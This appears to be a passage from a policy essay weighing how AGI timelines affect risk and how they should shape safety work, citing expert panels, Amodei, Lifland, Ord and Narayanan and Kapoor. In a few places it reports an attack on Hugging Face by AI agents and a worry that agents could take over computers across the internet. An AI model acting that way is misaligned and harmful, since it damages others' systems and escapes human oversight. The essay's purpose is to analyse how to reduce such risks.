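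MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives higher estimates for a nearer date. It asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that nobody takes further AI-specific precautions. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10%. Catastrophes included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, and harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms. This broader definition may explain much of the difference from the panel, together with the use of averages, which a few very worried experts can raise.

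### Why the panel can't settle the question

The experts said what they would expect *if* progress were slow, which is different from estimating the effect of slowing it. An expert imagining slow progress might suppose that governments had regulated AI strictly, or that the technology had turned out to be weaker than it looked. Either would be a good reason to lower her estimate of the risk, but the regulation or the weaker technology would be making the world safer, not the extra years. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its scenarios as a way to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, which is about as much as they can do.

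A slow start also isn't the same as a long timeline. Progress could be slow until 2030 and then speed up so much that AGI arrives in 2034, or it could be fairly quick until 2030 and then stall for 30 years. To find out how r changes with the arrival date, the institute would have to ask the same experts to estimate the risk if AGI first arrived in 2035 and if it first arrived in 2065.

The wording of the scenarios is also a problem. In November 2025 a critic complained that even the slow scenario in the panel's first survey assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Forecasters couldn't choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that forecasters only had to pick the scenario that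 matched best, and that some of them thought the slow one had already happened.

If the critic is right, experts picturing the slow scenario are still picturing fairly powerful AI, so the risk if progress really stopped could be lower than 2%.

Critics also noticed that the institute had reported one result as the probability of each scenario, when it had actually asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone who is 51% sure that rapid progress will happen, and that everybody will then recognise it, has no obvious way to answer that question. The institute corrected its wording. The mistake doesn't affect the risk forecasts in the table, but nobody can use those shares as probabilities to combine the 2% and the 10% into one overall estimate.

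### How extra years could help

Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is riskier because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt. The panel's forecasts about regulation show how much a few years might matter. The median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If AGI arrived in 2028, then, probably none of these governments would have restricted a release, but by 2040 at least one probably would have.

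Stopping one release takes far less ability than supervising AGI. Governments can also intervene for other reasons. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used its export-control rules to order the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as a restriction for the panel's purposes because the models had already been released.

Slower progress might protect democratic institutions. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some experts argued that rapid progress would give governments better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Governments that use these tools would be unlikely to listen to critics who say their AI is unsafe.

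Developers could also learn from weaker systems. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people wouldn't have just one chance to get AGI right. This gives researchers real failures to study, and it gives everyone else time to decide what they want AI to do while mistakes still do fairly little harm. It works best if there are many small steps between today's systems and AGI, and if companies stop to fix the problems they find.

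Public attention could also make a later arrival safer. Some panellists thought the death toll from AI would never reach 10% of humanity because smaller disasters would persuade governments to act first. With a 62% chance of at least one such disaster by 2050, a late AGI would be more likely than an early one to arrive after a disaster that people remember. It is much less certain that they would draw the right lesson from it.

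### How delay could make AGI more dangerous

OpenAI's 2023 statement also contains the best-known argument against wanting a long timeline. It describes four scenarios, in which AGI comes soon or late and "takeoff", the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, is fast or slow. According to the statement, as quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, many people at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

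Their main reason was a compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than anyone has yet used to train an AI system. Suppose every company stopped training new models for ten years, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years. When training resumed, the same budget would buy 32 times as much. A company could then skip straight to a far more powerful system, without building the intermediate ones that would have shown researchers what was going wrong.

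OpenAI also thought shorter timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate. In 2023 a handful of companies, mostly American, were building the most advanced models, and many of their leaders at least said they took the danger seriously. The number of developers is likely to grow if the cost of building a given system falls. If that cost halved every year, a $10 billion project would cost about $10 million after ten years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3% with three developers and about 26% with 30.

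A slow takeoff that began in 2045 would give people as much time with powerful systems as one that began in 2028, plus 17 more years beforehand. The argument therefore favors a short timeline only if AGI that arrives soon is more likely to come with a slow takeoff, and if that benefit outweighs the lost years.

Commenters on the forum post doubted the first of these claims. One pointed out that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the computing power they used, so AGI in the next few years might arrive with a large overhang anyway. Another asked why anyone who feared an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman was doing. A third thought ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

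Events since then have also weakened the argument. In September 2026 Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 statement that developers might have to slow down at critical moments. But by then Dario Amodei was warning that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, AGI may arrive soon without a slow takeoff.

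A later AGI may also have a design that makes earlier safety work much less useful. LLMs learn from so much human writing that they start with a good deal of information about what people value. A system that learned mostly by predicting video, or by trial and error in a simulated world, might lack that information. Steven Byrnes criticized Yann LeCun's design for this sort of gap. Laws and safety standards would probably transfer better than technical methods, since independent inspection is useful whatever the system's design.

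Complacency is harder to measure. People may stop worrying after years in which AI is useful and nothing terrible happens. A government that set up a safety agency in 2026 might abolish it in 2034 as a waste of money. Even an actual warning can be easy to ignore. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says people could dismiss the attack on Hugging Face because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, or because it looked like one company's failure.

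Delay might also prolong exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that postponing superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if AI is more dangerous than other threats, and to increase it if AI is relatively safe. For example, a ten-year delay that lowered AI risk from 10% to 9% would reduce the total risk only if the other dangers that superintelligence would have removed added up to less than one percentage point over those ten years.

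The expert panel's figures give a rough idea of how much risk a delay would add by prolonging exposure to other dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The remaining five points come to about 0.07 points a year, so a ten-year delay would add about 0.7 points even if AI would otherwise have removed every other danger. The experts apparently don't expect it to, since they attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow, which again leaves roughly five points for other causes. These are catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, not necessarily existential ones, and the calculations again combine separate medians. On these figures, a delay wouldn't have to make AI much safer to be worthwhile.

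### Different reasons for the same date

Most of these mechanisms depend on why AGI arrives late. A commenter on the forum post distinguished between two ten-year timelines: in one, researchers work on AGI for ten years until they succeed, and in the other, they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Only the first gives people ten years of increasingly capable systems to learn from. The next table applies the same distinction to an arrival in 2050.

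| Why AGI arrives in 2050 | What people can study beforehand | How the last stage might go |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have to solve many hard problems one at a time | A long series of gradually better systems | Probably gradual |
| Companies and governments deliberately slow down | Systems already close to AGI, perhaps for many years | Slow while the agreement holds, possibly very fast if it collapses |
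| Progress stalls until someone finds a new design | Older systems that may work quite differently | Possibly sudden, because plenty of computing power is available |

Andrej Karpathy's 2025 forecast belonged in the first row because he expected steady work on difficult but solvable problems. LeCun's view is closer to the third row because he expects a new kind of system to replace LLMs, although he also expects that system to improve gradually. If both had given 2050 as their median, Karpathy would have had better reason to expect useful warning and practice.

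How much a deliberate slowdown helps depends heavily on who agrees to it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that need different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and the US government acting alone might secure one to three years. A leading company that relied only on its lead over competitors would have two to nine months. With hardly any support inside the company, a small team would have to do what it could with limited computing power.

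An international agreement could still create an overhang if it restricted training but let companies keep buying chips. Limits on chips would reduce that danger, though countries would have to trust each other's chip figures or find a way to check them.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei asks companies to slow the improvement of AI without stopping it. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend the time on alignment. He considers this urgent because he thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take control of computers across the internet.

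He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express, he would use a slowdown for better day-to-day operations at AI companies, alignment with human values, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

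The bacteria comparison weakens the case for taking comfort in a long timeline. If Amodei is right, a year with systems close to AGI is much more useful than a year with weak ones, and 20 years before such systems exist might teach researchers very little. He probably overstates this, because governments could have used the time after 2023 to train inspectors and write laws, and neither required a model capable of deception.

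*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare taking the same pause earlier or later, with the same share of work going to safety. Stronger AI models make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to become outdated. But waiting leaves the systems that come before the pause less protected.

Suppose a pause now would produce 10 useful safety findings, 5 of which would still apply to AGI, and the same pause in three years would produce 12, 11 of which would. The later pause would be better preparation for AGI, but it wouldn't make the systems that companies build in the next three years any safer. If one of those systems could cause an irreversible disaster, the earlier pause might be better.

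In one of the model's scenarios, a leading company uses its whole 12-month lead to pause and moves its research computing power to safety. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as it would if safety kept its usual share, so the one-year pause produces over two years' worth of ordinary safety progress instead of one. The 2.16 figure comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it in a real pause.

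In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back, and that the right choices could make the risk "very small". In the formula, he thinks r depends largely on people's choices. On this view, a later arrival lowers r only if people make better choices in the meantime.

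Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that people should slow down but thinks a year or two is nowhere near enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei's request makes sense if researchers are close to knowing how to align superintelligence, but Lifland doesn't believe they are, even with AI helping them.

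Lifland's group also estimated how much time some of Amodei's proposals would gain. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Even if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, according to the group's median estimate. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. If the company kept to that throughout the takeoff, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later.

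Postponing one large training run by six weeks while the company's other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low, and all of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

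## How longer timelines change the choice of safety work

Someone who moves her median AGI forecast from 2030 to 2050 has good reason to change which safety work she does, but much less reason to cut back on it. A student who starts a PhD in 2026 can use it if AGI arrives in 2050, but probably not if it arrives in 2029. A company that already runs AI agents on its network needs good security in either case.

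### Planning for a range of dates

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that it is a mistake to plan around a median, because experts disagree too much, and are too unsure individually, for anyone to rely on a single year. He divides the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 into US presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

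Ord warns policymakers not to treat uncertainty about timelines as permission to pick the most convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts say it might not. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he expects it to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

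He advises preparing for both early and late AGI. People are least prepared for AGI that comes soon, so he wants governments and academics to put somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results.

One of his examples is writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact. He used to believe that was too long. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts gave a 35 to 65% chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028. On those figures, a book started now would keep at most 35 to 65% of its value, and probably less, because such AI could also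 arrive between 2028 and 2031.

Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Both projects succeeded, so they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how often slow projects succeed. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

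If AGI arrives later, the world it arrives in is also harder to predict. In 2028 the United States will probably have the same president and the same leading AI companies as today. By 2035, Ord points out, a financial bubble may have burst and ruined some of those companies, China may have built its own chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should rely less on today's politicians and executives, and should avoid claims that will discredit them if the next decade passes without a transformation.

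### The case for early arrival

In 2015, almost everyone thought AGI was much more likely to come late than soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that safety researchers might still be doing too little about the chance that it would come soon. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "late" as 20 to 70 years away.

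He gave two main reasons. People have a better idea of what will help if AGI comes soon, because the systems and institutions involved will be more familiar. And if it comes later, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so an extra year of work today will make less difference.

The second reason depends on how the returns to work diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, and therefore that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. Going from 100 years of research to 200 would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year of research would be worth ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

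He compared the value of an extra year of work on each problem by multiplying three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late, how relevant today's work would be to each, and how much more work the late problem would eventually receive. The median estimates from the colleagues he asked were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable, even though early arrival was judged much less likely. But the estimates varied widely, and the product ranges from about 0.12 with the lowest answer for each ratio to about 150 with the highest.

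Cotton-Barratt also saw a reason to favour work on late arrival, since it leaves people time to recruit others. In his second model, work attracts more work, so increasing the total so far by 1% also increases every future total by 1%. An extra year of work then matters most for whichever problem has received less. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable.

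He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts and only weakly favoured more work on scenarios where AGI arrives early.

### The case for work that takes decades

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued for more long-term safety work in a 2023 forum post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075, though he stressed that these were very rough guesses. He wrote that if AGI came within five years, everyone would die, because nobody would have solved alignment by then. He concluded that people who can't help in that case should work on things that would help in 20 or 50 years.

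Benson-Tilsen and Cotton-Barratt disagree about how much an extra year of work could achieve if AGI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt's model gives that year a high value because the problem might be easy enough for a small effort to solve. Benson-Tilsen is confident that the problem is very hard, so he thinks a small effort would almost certainly fail. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his model suits only problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's confidence should therefore ignore the 3.3 figure, while someone who thinks alignment might be fairly easy should take it more seriously.

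Benson-Tilsen also thinks slow projects would get too little money even if everyone agreed on the correct forecast. Suppose ten funders all believe there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. Each pays for the few projects that look best on that forecast, which are all quick. Nobody pays for anything that would help in the other 30% of cases, although each funder chose reasonably. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funding. Funders could avoid this by checking what the others already support.

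He particularly favours research on making people more intelligent. He argues that if today's researchers can't solve alignment in time but more intelligent people could, producing such people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. This research would make little sense to anyone who expects AGI in 2030.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that people in AI safety don't properly separate believing that AGI is near from being committed to working together against the danger. If they confuse the two, a researcher who gives 2075 as her date for AGI may sound as if she has stopped caring, though Benson-Tilsen gives that date himself and clearly still cares.

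### When early work breaks even

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2039, roughly as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects, and an 80% chance that it arrives later or never. A researcher has to choose between a year of work that helps only if AGI comes early and a year that helps only if it doesn't. Because early AGI is a quarter as likely, the first option has to do four times as much good when it helps to match the second in expected value.

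The next table repeats the calculation for other forecasts. The comparison is rough because the forecasters define AGI differently and their forecast periods end between 2033 and 2039.

| Forecast | Chance of early arrival | Good that early work must do, compared with late work |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, low end | 3% | 32 times as much |
| Benson-Tilsen, high end | 10% | 9 times as much |
| Expert panel | 20% | 4 times as much |
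| Ord | about 50% | about the same |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 76% | a third as much |

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the medians for relevance and total work imply that an extra year does 15 times as much good if AGI comes early. This ratio is far higher than the panel's forecast requires, and would justify early work even if the chance of early arrival were only about 6%. In his second model the ratio is 3, slightly less than the forecast requires. These estimates are 11 years old and come from five people, so they can't settle the choice.

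The 80% also includes the panel's 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. If late work is useless in that case, early work has to do only three times as much good as late work. Most projects are also useful in more than one scenario. If the early project kept a quarter of its value when AGI arrived between 2039 and 2100, it would have to do only about 1.7 times as much good. Work that stays useful whenever AGI arrives is therefore attractive on most forecasts.

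### Work that gains from a longer horizon

Training researchers is much more valuable if AGI arrives late. A PhD student may produce little useful work for several years, but after 20 years she may have trained a dozen others. Basic theory is also more valuable then, because nobody can predict how long it will take to understand something like why a machine would accept correction.

Safety methods that don't depend on LLMs are also worth more on a long timeline, because another design has more time to replace LLMs. Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs get most of their concepts from their training data and can't rework them for new situations as people do, so he expects AGI to need new ideas. If he is right, a technique for monitoring an LLM's written reasoning might be useless for AGI. But theory that fits any design is harder to test, and someone who expects AGI by 2029 would be better off studying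 the models companies are building now.

With more time, campaigners can also try for laws that take years to pass, build support for them in several parties, and push for inspectors trained to enforce them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now, though a long horizon might seem to be a reason to save money for later. In the group's model, which accounts for timelines and diminishing returns, the earlier recommendation to spend just over 1% of the available money each year could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule.

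### Work that is needed on any timeline

Other safety work is necessary no matter when AGI arrives. People already use AI models, so somebody has to test them. Test results become outdated when a company replaces its model, but the testers can use their skills on the next one. Better security might have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and preventing that attack would have been just as valuable if AGI were 50 years away.

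Requiring companies to report incidents lets others learn from failures while those failures are still small. A longer timeline is, if anything, a reason to start sooner, because investigators will have more years of records to learn from before AGI arrives.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. But it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from making useful products. Liability is also a poor way to prevent extinction, because nobody would be alive afterwards to sue.

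### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when AI improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity, which took almost 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories had to reorganise around it.

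They would object to the break-even calculation because, in their view, nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' numbers are only personal judgements. The same objection applies to the chance that AGI arrives by 2039. It is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but anyone with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

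Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. This includes protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts, building early warning systems, and requiring companies to report incidents. They think these measures would help whatever happens with AI.

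They also want to encourage competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. They mostly oppose restricting who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few companies controlled the technology, a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it.

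*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, predicts slow economic change but still takes misuse seriously. It points out that a criminal doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. It recommends that experts use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and that companies screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully. It admits that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

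Their policies also appeal to people who reject their forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal, which makes it more important to keep strengthening defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience as part of a country's strategy for competing in AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but they don't dismiss it. According to Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and is glad that people are researching them.

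### Common ground with the authors of AI 2027

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Two months later, they and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups still disagreed about the long term, but they agreed on 11 points about the next few years and what to do.

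They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, so current systems shouldn't have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that a company making very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

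In the same statement, both sides said that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland were predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the agreement about timing may no longer hold. But audits and whistleblower protections would be at least as useful if AGI came sooner. Getting governments to act is the harder problem. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on the measures both sides supported.

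The two sides disagree most about what happens once AI can automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side predicts that AI will start repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They consider solving alignment essential because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other controls will help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved, and that progress will depend on slow real-world experience.

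Timelines affect policy on open models. Releasing these models gives hospitals and small companies better defences if AI remains a normal technology, but it could make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall if AI is about to become superintelligent.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said that his and Kapoor's framework was correct "unless and until" there was a sudden break in progress, such as AI improving itself. On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will try to measure how close such a break is. They plan to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects and repeat the tests as models improve. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.
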